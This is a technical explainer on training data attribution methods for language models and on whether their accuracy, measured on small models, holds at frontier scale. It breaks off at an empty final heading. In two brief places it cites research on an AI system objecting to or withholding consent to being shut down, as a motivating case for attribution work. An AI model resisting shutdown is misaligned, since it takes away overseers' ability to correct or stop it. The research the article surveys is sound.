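# Does training data attribution tested on small language models stay accurate at frontier scale?

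## What is attribution accuracy, and why is it measured on small models?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine learning model. For a large language model, the examples are passages of text, often hundreds of millions of them, and the behaviour is usually the probability that the model gives to a particular output. Researchers use the estimates to debug models and choose training data, and some hope to use them to pay the owners of the text. When a chatbot objects to being shut down, its answer might be a patchwork of phrases from the training text, or it might reflect something more general. Knowing which passages influenced the answer would help AI safety researchers tell which explanation is right.

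An attribution method is accurate to the extent that its estimates match what would happen if someone changed the training data and retrained the model. Researchers can test this directly on a small model, but retraining a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, costs too much. Nearly everything known about accuracy therefore comes from models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone who applies the methods to a much larger model is extrapolating.

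### One query

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", where the right completion is "USA". The query is the output whose causes we want to find, here "USA" after that prompt. Some passages in a corpus like this may describe the college. Many more mention the USA without the college, and could have taught the model that "USA" is a good guess whenever a prompt asks for a country. Training data attribution tries to identify which passages are responsible for the output.

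The cleanest way to find out is to delete one passage, retrain the model, and measure how much less probable "USA" becomes. This change is the passage's leave-one-out effect. Scoring every passage this way requires one retraining per training example, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call infeasible for large language models. The measurement is also noisy. Training starts from random values and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical text produce different models, and that difference can easily hide the effect of one passage among millions.

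### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model, with no retraining. In the form that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give, the influence of a training example z on a measured quantity f is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained parameters, f is a measurement on the query (such as the log-probability of "USA"), and L is the loss, which training reduces and which is high when the model assigns a text low probability.

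The formula is easiest to read from the right. The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how the loss on passage z would change if each parameter moved a little. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Extra weight on z shifts the parameters less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, and more where it is flat. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this and gives an estimate of how far the parameters would move. Multiplying by the query gradient, ∇f(θ), then gives an estimate of how much that movement affects "USA".

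A poor estimate of the middle term, the inverse Hessian, can change the ranking of training examples even when both gradients are exact. Suppose a model has two parameters, both gradients are (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Ignoring the sign, the two directions contribute 1/10 and 1/0.1, for a total of 10.1, nearly all of it from the flatter direction. Without the Hessian, the two directions would count equally.

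The derivation gives z a small extra weight in the training loss and calculates how the best parameters change as that weight moves away from zero. With N training examples, a weight of 1/N is equivalent to adding another copy of z, and −1/N to deleting it. The result is a linear approximation, so the estimated effects of adding and deleting z are equal in size and opposite in sign. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks. The matrix is also too large to store, with about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 124 million parameters. Practical methods use a smaller approximation, such as EK-FAC, which breaks each layer's share of the matrix into two small factors.

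### Checking against retrained models

The usual test of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It measures how well an attribution method predicts the effect of removing many training examples at once. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, each perhaps half of it, trains a new model on each subset, and records the model's loss on a query. The evaluator also adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, which gives a prediction without retraining. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded losses, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one.

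If four subsets have a predicted order of 1, 2, 3, 4 and an actual order, after retraining, of 1, 3, 2, 4, the ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula for n items is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Four items have 24 possible orders, and four of those score 0.8 or more against the prediction, so guessing would do as well one time in six. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models.

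Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that using few subsets biases the score. Their correction would turn the 0.8 above into 1.0, which mostly reflects how little four subsets can establish about one query. Randomness in training also pulls the score towards zero. For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, they derive that the measured value equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of training runs per subset and λ is the ratio of the variance due to randomness to the variance due to the data. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, λ was about 0.39 on the WikiText-2 corpus. One run per subset would then lower the correlation by 15%, and five runs by just under 4%. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, and a single run would cut the correlation by more than half. Two studies that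 average over different numbers of runs can therefore report different scores for the same method.

Summing scores assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of the effects of its members. This assumption fails for two copies of the same sentence, since deleting either one may change nothing while deleting both changes a lot. Park and colleagues adopted it because the vast majority of attribution methods already make it.

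### Checking without retraining

Three other yardsticks avoid training from scratch, and each of them swaps the leave-one-out question for a different one.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) starts from the finished model and finds the parameters that minimize

(average change in the model's outputs on the training data) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ are the parameters at the end of training, ε is the extra weight on example z, and λ (unrelated to the noise ratio above) sets the penalty for moving away. The first term measures change with a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance built from the loss itself. In words: adjust the model to take more or less account of z, while keeping both its outputs and its parameters near where they were. Unlike the classical derivation, this has a definite answer for a network that never reached a minimum, and influence functions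 approximate it better than they approximate retraining. Grosse and colleagues used it as their standard. They left open how well the PBRF itself captures the training effects that people care about, so a method could match it perfectly and still mispredict a retrained model.

Chang and colleagues devised the tail-patch test for models that would take too much compute to retrain. It is cruder than retraining but needs less compute. They train the final saved model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the training settings unchanged, and measure how far the probability of the target ("USA") rises. They average this rise over the method's ten highest-ranked passages for each of 5,415 factual queries. The test measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, whereas the leave-one-out question is about removing it from the whole run. The test also covers only the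 top of the ranking, so it misses important passages that the method ranked too low.

Fact-retrieval tests measure whether the method finds documents that state the queried fact. The common measures are recall@10, the share of queries with such a document among the top ten, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first such document (1/4 if it ranks fourth). These tests involve no intervention on the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes them from the LDS for this reason, since they test whether known supporting examples rank first, while the LDS tests predictions about retrained models.

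BM25, a standard text-search formula based on shared words, does not use the model, yet Chang and colleagues found that it beat every gradient-based method at retrieving sentences that state a fact. In the tail-patch test, however, those sentences raised the target probability less than half as much as the ones chosen by TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. A high retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the text that influenced the model. For many queries, no document states the answer in the way that one can state where Carleton College is. Grosse and colleagues, for example, studied a dialogue in which an AI assistant withholds consent to being shut down.

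A method that does well on one causal measure may not do well on another. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that leave-one-out scores concern removing an example and retraining, influence functions concern reweighting it slightly and re-optimizing locally, and plain gradient similarity concerns a single update. On a simple classifier of clothing images, where they could compute the quantities accurately, the ranking from a one-step update was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from an infinitesimal re-optimization. Nobody has shown that the gap is as wide in language models, but the tail-patch test is a one-step test, and success on it does not imply a high LDS.

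### What retraining costs

A common estimate of the number of operations in one training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces this approximation to OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws. By this estimate, training the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens (about twenty per parameter) takes 6 × 1.24 × 10⁸ × 2.5 × 10⁹, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. An LDS evaluation with 400 such runs takes about 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations. A single processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about three weeks.

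DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a model whose developer has published both its weights and its size. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training compute for a model built this way is calculated from the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does in its table of training compute. One run takes 6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and 400 runs take 3.9 × 10²⁷. The processor that needed three weeks for the small model's 400 runs would need some 300,000 years for these. One training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses as much computation as 13,000 complete 400-run evaluations of the small model. Training on half-size subsets halves the computation for both models and leaves the ratio unchanged.

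Literal leave-one-out would take even more compute. The smallest model that Chang and colleagues trained had 154 million parameters, and training it for two passes through C4 took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Retraining it without each of the 365 million passages in turn would take about 10²⁹ operations, more than twenty-five times the compute of the 400 DeepSeek runs.

Published checks are often smaller than the GPT-2 calculation suggests. In *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 400 times, but they were fine-tuning it, which means training an already trained model further, here on a small corpus. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes training from scratch on 100 random halves of a dataset. For language modelling, the full dataset was WikiText-103, which has about 119 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro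 was trained on about 280,000 times as much text as that full dataset. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens using a different design. They removed all the text bearing on one grammatical pattern or fact and retrained once. They say it is unclear whether their findings hold at larger scale.

The two models above differ in cost per run by a factor of five million, and better statistics will not close that gap. The corrections that Vary and colleagues propose are a real saving for a university laboratory, but they reduce the number of retrainings needed to reproduce a standard five-run LDS only by a factor of two to five.

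So researchers use a different test for large models. The Bergson library, for example, offers the LDS for models that researchers can retrain hundreds of times, and fact retrieval as a proxy for larger ones. An apparent difference or agreement between small and large models may therefore come from the change of test.

### Three kinds of transfer

The question of whether small-model results "hold" at frontier scale combines three separate questions, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

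Accuracy transfer means that an attribution method is about as accurate when run on a large model as when run on a small one. For example, if a method's scores on a small model reach an LDS of 0.4 against retrained small models, its scores on a large model should reach about 0.4 against retrained large models. This is the kind of transfer that matters to someone who computes attributions on the frontier model itself.

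Score transfer means computing attribution scores on a small proxy model and using them to predict how a large model would respond to the same change in training data, without running the attribution method on the large model. This only works if the two models learn similar things from the same text.

Order transfer is the more modest question of whether the attribution method that is best on small models is still best on large ones, however well or badly all the methods perform. It matters for choosing which method to use.

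An attribution method can stay accurate at larger scale even if the scores it computes on a small model don't apply to a large one. For example, a method that computes the effect of every example exactly is accurate at any size. But if the small model learned "USA" from passages that merely repeat the word, and the large model learned it from descriptions of the college, the small model's scores would be a poor guide to the large one. The reverse is also possible. Suppose both models learn from the same passages, but the curvature approximation gets worse with size, so a method with an LDS of 0.4 on the small model gets only 0.1 on the large one. The small model's scores might still predict the large model's losses with an LDS close to 0.4, in which case it would be better to use them than to run the method on the large model.

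In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found that attribution scores can transfer from small models to a large one almost without loss and still be weak predictors. They used TRAK, the gradient-based method from Park and colleagues' paper, to compute scores from image classifiers of many sizes, and tested all the scores against retrained copies of the largest. Scores from the largest model itself reached an LDS of only 0.21, and scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller reached at least 0.19.

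Chang and colleagues provide an example of methods keeping their order while accuracy changes, though their experiments mainly scaled up the pool of candidates. TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when picking fact-stating sentences out of about 300 distractors per query. Its MRR fell to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences, which they blame largely on the kind of gradient it uses and on a missing normalization step. BM25 had beaten gradient-based methods in earlier tests on small candidate sets, and it beat them again in the full search. The small experiments were therefore a good guide to which tool finds such sentences best, but not to how accurate TRAK would be in the full search.

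The ranking of attribution methods can also change from one task to another, even when model size stays the same. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods on models trained on about 5 billion tokens. K-FAC (EK-FAC without a correction to the eigenvalues) did best on all four grammatical patterns they tested, while TrackStar did best on facts.

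## How accurate are the methods on small models?

The attribution method MAGIC can be almost perfectly accurate on a small language model, but it needs several training runs' worth of computation for each query. The methods that researchers run on large models need less computation and are far less accurate.

### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the influence function's assumption that training reached a minimum. It treats the training run as one long calculation. The inputs are a weight for each training example (1 for normal training, 0 to remove the example), and the output is the finished model's loss on the query. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of that loss with respect to each example's weight.

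A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show how. Suppose θ starts at 0, the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)², and the learning rate is 0.5, so each training step moves θ halfway to the example. Training on a = 1 and then on b = 2 takes θ to 0.5 and then to 1.25. If the quantity of interest is the final θ, MAGIC works backwards:

1. The derivative of the final θ with respect to itself is 1.
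2. In the second step, b moved θ by 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75, so the influence of b is 0.75.
3. That step also halved any difference that already existed in θ, so the derivative going back past it becomes 0.5.
4. In the first step, a moved θ by 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying by the 0.5 from the previous line gives a an influence of 0.25.

Skipping b leaves θ at 0.5, a drop of 0.75, and skipping a leaves it at 1, a drop of 0.25. Both predictions are exactly right. Skipping both leaves θ at 0, a drop of 1.25, but the two influences add up to only 1. Ilyas and Engstrom saw the same pattern in real models. The LDS was close to 1 when they removed a random 1% of the data and lower when they removed 20%.

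The backward pass needs the state of the model at every training step, in reverse order. Storing every state of a long run would take too much space, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it performs about T + T log T steps of computation and keeps about log T states. The Bergson library from Quirke and colleagues also has a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to T, but it stores about √T states, or roughly 100 for a run of 10,000 steps.

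Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that, in practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one query would take between 2.9 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps gets no scores.

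Ilyas and Engstrom also hold every random choice fixed when they retrain, so they predict how one particular model would have differed with different training data. Someone choosing data for a new run would want the average effect over many possible runs. MAGIC can estimate that only by repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds.

### Splitting the run into segments

In the example, going back past a training step multiplied earlier influences by 0.5. In general the factor is 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A long run has one such factor for every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which avoids computing these factors one by one. It splits the run into segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as unchanging within each,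 using a few saved checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments). *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists the further assumption that gradients and curvature are independent of each other within a segment.

With constant curvature, the long product becomes a short formula. If an example pushes on a parameter equally at each of K steps, the earliest pushes shrink the most, and the total effect is proportional to

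(1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h

As K grows, the power shrinks to zero and leaves 1/h, the inverse Hessian in the ordinary influence function. The influence function therefore corresponds to training forever. In the earlier example, the two directions have curvature 10 and 0.1. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives 0.1 in the steep direction, the same as the influence function. In the flat direction it gives 0.95, while the influence function gives 10. The influence function overstates the effect in the flat direction about tenfold because training stopped long before the parameter had moved as far as it would if training continued forever.

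An effect from an early segment then shrinks again in each later one, so SOURCE can account for when the model saw an example. It still uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature in each segment, so EK-FAC's errors carry over. It also needs the intermediate checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders have only the final checkpoint for models such as Llama and Qwen, so they can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning.

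### Scores on GPT-2

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models, and largely followed Ilyas and Engstrom's setup.

| Method | LDS (95% interval) | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | the whole training run, once per query |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | a few checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | the final model |
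| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | the final model, with compressed gradients |

The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of subsets probably doesn't explain the order. Methods higher in the ranking also take more compute per query. Those at the bottom can reuse their computations on the training data for thousands of queries, which is why researchers use them on large corpora.

MAGIC's score is higher partly because the random choices were fixed, which removes noise. Vary and colleagues estimate that this noise would cut a single-run correlation by about 15% on GPT-2. But this noise probably explains little of the gap between MAGIC and the other methods. Quirke and colleagues describe their SOURCE and EK-FAC scores as comparable to earlier ones, and Bae and colleagues had already reduced the noise in theirs by averaging at least five runs per subset.

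A more serious limitation is that this test used fine-tuning, so none of the pretraining text received a score. Ilyas and Engstrom's other language-model test has the same limitation. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. MAGIC scored 0.97 when they removed 1% of the data, while the two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. So MAGIC stayed accurate on a model more than ten times larger, but only for a short final stage of training.

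Scores may be lower for a full training run than for fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) ran MAGIC on a fine-tuned language model and on an image classifier trained from scratch. MAGIC scored above 0.99 on the language model whether they removed 1% or 5% of the data, but on the classifier it scored 0.91 at 1% and 0.78 at 5%. The two experiments also differ in data, architecture and optimizer, so they are only weak evidence that training from scratch lowers the scores.

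The methods that use less compute can be more accurate than the table shows if researchers train several small models and average the attribution scores from each. Vary and colleagues can predict the gain from averaging over a large group of models using as few as two, to within 0.005 on WikiText-2. At frontier scale there is usually only one finished model to analyse, so an LDS that depends on averaging overstates how well the same method would do at that scale.

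### Sharing the cost among queries

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the compute MAGIC needs for many queries. Differentiation is linear, so a single backward pass can start from a weighted sum of many queries' gradients and return the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Their method runs a limited number of these passes and estimates each query's scores as the best combination of the results. Finding that combination requires the overlap between each query and each result, which one extra forward pass through training computes for all the queries at once. They credit this observation to Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*.

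Researchers tested a version of MAGIC that uses fewer backward passes on a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of simple children's stories. For 500 queries, full MAGIC needs 500 backward passes and had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.995. The LDS was 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50, so cutting the passes tenfold lowered the score by about 60%. If each pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs, 50 passes still take as much as 150 to 250 runs. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added queries without adding passes.

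Gunn presents a separate scheme with a proof. To predict a model's output to within an error ε, the scheme needs computation and storage that grow roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error roughly quadruples both. The proof assumes that the training process has a property called stability, and Gunn supports this assumption for real training with a minimal set of experiments on microgpt, a toy language model. Neither method yet offers accuracy near MAGIC's with computation and storage needs that would be practical for a frontier model.

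### Pretraining with and without a pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining, using GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they compared a model trained on all the text with one trained without the sentences that a filter had flagged for that pattern. They tested both models on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and kept the pairs where only the model trained on all the text preferred the correct sentence. For those pairs, that model evidently needed the removed sentences, as a group, to make the correct choice.

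They then applied the attribution methods to the full model and scored a sample of five million training sentences. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct member of the pair minus its influence on the incorrect one. The result they report is precision@10, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contain the pattern. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, it was:

| Pattern | Example | Queries | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
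|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 69 | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore | 33 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | 191 | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 354 | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

Gradient similarity compares the two gradients without any curvature correction.

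For facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. This had a much smaller effect. Among facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% in the 5.6-billion-token model, and from 20.5% to 17.3% in a model they trained on Wikipedia. On the first corpus, they had only 52 facts left to use as queries, and the best precision@10 was 35%. On Wikipedia, they had only 261, and the best precision@10 was 26%.

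These figures are an uncertain measure of accuracy. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia facts, 19% of the sentences mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. A sentence that mentions only France could still have made "France" a likelier answer, or it could rank highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts. About 22% of the top-ten sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Finding out which explanation is right would require retraining the model without these sentences. The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "which" questions caught only 62% of the sentences that had the pattern, so some of the apparent misses in the table may be correct.

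The trend with training length is the result most relevant to larger models. Precision on reflexives was much higher in models trained on less text, while precision on the other three patterns changed only modestly. Model size also varied, however. The models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens have 125 million parameters, and the one trained on 5.6 billion tokens has 356 million. K-FAC retrieved 7,361 sentences with reflexives at 130 million tokens, 5,019 at 1.3 billion and 4,448 at 5.6 billion. Most of this drop occurred between the two models of the same size, which suggests that the extra text contributed more to it than the extra parameters did. Each training budget had only one random seed.

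Lower precision could mean that K-FAC got worse, or that the better-trained models learned reflexives partly from related sentences, such as "The boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues found many such sentences among the retrieved ones that lacked the pattern. They also cite a concurrent experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did.

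BM25's results show that a method can have high precision without measuring influence. BM25 ignores the model, yet its precision on reflexives was 100%. When the two sentences in a pair differ only in "himself" and "herself", subtracting their scores amounts to searching for the word "himself", and every sentence with that word counts as a hit. BM25 also matched the best attribution method on "which" questions, but it did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

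Different versions of K-FAC can give quite different scores. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients of both queries and training sentences. Grosse and colleagues had proposed simplifying only the query gradients, so that one pass over the training data can serve a batch of queries. With 16 queries per pattern, the rank correlation between the two versions' scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.75 across patterns, while their precision differed by at most six percentage points. A small-model test of one version may therefore be weak evidence about the individual scores that another version produces on a large model.

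### Does the best method stay the best?

If the ranking of methods changes when only the task changes, a ranking from small models is a poor guide to larger ones. K-FAC's lead on grammar looks fairly solid, but TrackStar's lead on facts was narrow. When Sindlinger and colleagues changed how they decided which pairs a model had learned, K-FAC's precision on reflexives rose from 30% to 46%, but the order of the three methods stayed the same on every grammar pattern. The order of the other two methods is less stable across patterns. Gradient similarity beat TrackStar by a wide margin on "which" questions but lost to it on the other three patterns.

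Benchmark results differ most for BM25. Chang and colleagues found it better than gradient methods at finding sentences that state a fact, while Sindlinger and colleagues found it worse. Part of the difference comes from Sindlinger and colleagues' scoring rule, which subtracts a sentence's score for an incorrect version of the query from its score for the correct version. For a query such as "Paris is in France", the incorrect version also mentions Paris, so the subtraction cancels "Paris" and BM25 matches only on "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct version only, BM25 improved substantially on the same facts and models.

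*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* identifies other causes of inaccuracy by changing one property of the corpus at a time. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found under 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's accuracy to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. Changing the number of facts had less effect. BM25 did well throughout, because each invented fact contained distinctive words that also appeared in the query.

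TRAK's lead over EK-FAC therefore reversed even though the model stayed the same. Common facts appear many times in pretraining corpora, so the single-document result is the less relevant of the two for a frontier model.

The same study found that much of the failure came from how the methods add up evidence within a document. The usual training loss gives each token a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. If the model has learned a fact well and p is 0.99, the token that states the fact contributes only a hundredth of what it would without this factor, and tokens the model is less certain about outweigh it. The researchers removed the 1 − p factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For the simplest method, a product of gradients, recall in one setting rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

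They also tested the change on an older collection of real facts by removing the documents that each method ranked highest, retraining the model, and measuring how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means a better method. Removing the 1 − p factor raised TRAK's figure from 8% to 40%. With both changes, EK-FAC went from 30% to 46% and the plain product of gradients from 7% to 23%. EK-FAC stayed first and the plain product last. In the retrieval test, the same changes had brought the plain product level with EK-FAC, so the order of methods changed less in the retraining test.

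*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares the scores from 12 methods on five tasks, using seven models from three families, all fine-tuned with LoRA. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, ranked the training examples moderately similarly, while methods that use different kinds agreed little, to a degree that depended on the task. This pattern held across model families and sizes.

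That stability is mildly encouraging for order transfer, because it suggests that changing the model affects how the methods relate to each other less than changing the task does. But Schoenegger and Roth did not check the scores against retrained models. Two methods could disagree in the same way at every model size even if one were more accurate on small models and the other on large ones.

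## Does the same training data matter to small and large models?

Small and large language models respond similarly when researchers replace one source of training text with another, such as books with scientific papers. The evidence for this similarity is weaker when the changes to the data are smaller. This matters when researchers use a small model as a proxy to compute attribution scores for a large one, because the scores describe single documents or even single tokens.

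### Replacing whole sources

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets and measured their losses on six test sets. Six of the training sets came from one source each, such as arXiv papers, books or Wikipedia. For the other four, automatic methods picked text suited to a chosen task. If small models do better on a test after training on books than after training on Wikipedia, we want to know whether the largest models do too.

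Larger models also received proportionally more training text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A proxy with 57 million parameters is 13 times smaller than the 760-million-parameter model, but took 175 times less compute to train. Khaddaj and colleagues report how well its losses predicted those of the larger model:

| Test set | What it contains | R² |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 0.99 |
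| HellaSwag | passages that need a sensible ending | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | story passages that need a last word | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | a mixture of many sources | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | questions about a given passage | 0.65 |

R² is the share of the variation in the large model's losses, across the ten training sets, that a straight-line fit to the small model's losses explains. The 40-million-parameter proxy used 370 times less compute than the largest model, but its losses still correlated highly with the large model's on four test sets. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA. For SQuAD, this may be because all four task-specific training sets targeted it and may contain text that helps with it in ways only a larger model can use.

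These are averages over many test items, but attribution usually concerns a single query. On individual items, the 57-million-parameter proxy still tracked the large model for the great majority of HellaSwag passages, but tracked it less well on SQuAD questions.

Khaddaj and colleagues found that a small proxy model can predict a large model's losses on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, even when the proxy's answers are no better than guesses. Suppose a small model gives the right ending a probability of 5% after training on Wikipedia and 10% after training on books, while it gives a wrong ending 30% both times. It answers wrongly in both cases, but its loss on the right ending is 3.0 after Wikipedia and 2.3 after books. The loss therefore shows which text helped more, even before the model can answer correctly.

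The high correlations are weaker evidence about single documents, because whole sources differ so much. If the effects that both models share have ten times the standard deviation of the effects on which they disagree, R² is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the training sets were so similar that the shared effects varied only as much as the disagreements, R² would be 0.5. Removing one web page from a corpus is a far smaller change than replacing books with arXiv papers, and this experiment does not show how large the disagreement would be for such a small change.

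The range of model sizes is also narrow. The largest model was trained on about twenty tokens per parameter, which took roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 140,000 times as many, and the correlations had begun to weaken at a gap of only 370-fold.

### Choosing between similar corpora

Developers often have to choose between corpora that differ only in how they were filtered or mixed. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 such corpora. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and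 took roughly 2% of the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter models.

So small models ranked about one pair of corpora in five incorrectly. Some of those errors must be noise, since two corpora can be almost equally good and repeated runs of the 1-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. But Magnusson and colleagues saw the performance trends for different corpora cross frequently as models grew, though they had difficulty telling real crossings from noise.

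How well small models predict also depends on the task. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, they were reliable with 100,000 times less compute than the target model. On SocialIQA, which asks about social situations, predictions were poor at every size. On two programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy was nearly useless for choosing a corpus, but choosing by the probability they gave to the correct answer was right about 80% of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues found the same effect in models that answer at chance. However, switching from accuracy to probability made no difference on two mathematics benchmarks. For some abilities, a small model's probabilities may carry no useful information about which text would help a large model.

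A ranking of corpora can also change when model size stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on a web corpus and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original came out ahead at one learning rate, and the stricter version came out ahead at a slightly higher one. Their explanation starts from a single training step, which changes the test loss by approximately

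−η · (g_test · g_train) + (η²/2) · g_trainᵀ · H · g_train

Here η is the learning rate, g_test and g_train are the gradients of the test loss and the training loss, and H is the Hessian of the test loss. The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that lowers the test loss. The second term corrects for curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate.

Suppose the gradient product is 1.0 for corpus A and 0.9 for corpus B, and the curvature factor is 4 for A and 1 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0090, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.080 and B by 0.085, so B looks better.

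Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models with a tiny learning rate. They ranked 23 corpora with the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and compared that ranking with one from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each corpus. The two rankings differed greatly when GPT-2 was trained at a standard learning rate, but their rank correlation was above 0.95 when the rate was at least thirty times smaller. The researchers also prove that a small enough learning rate preserves the order of datasets in wide random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models.

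This is mildly encouraging for score transfer. With a tiny learning rate the first term dominates, and the simplest attribution methods use that term, a plain product of gradients, as their score. But the experiment compared whole corpora, so it shows only that ranking corpora by the total effect of their millions of documents gives the same order across model sizes.

### Do rankings reverse at larger scale?

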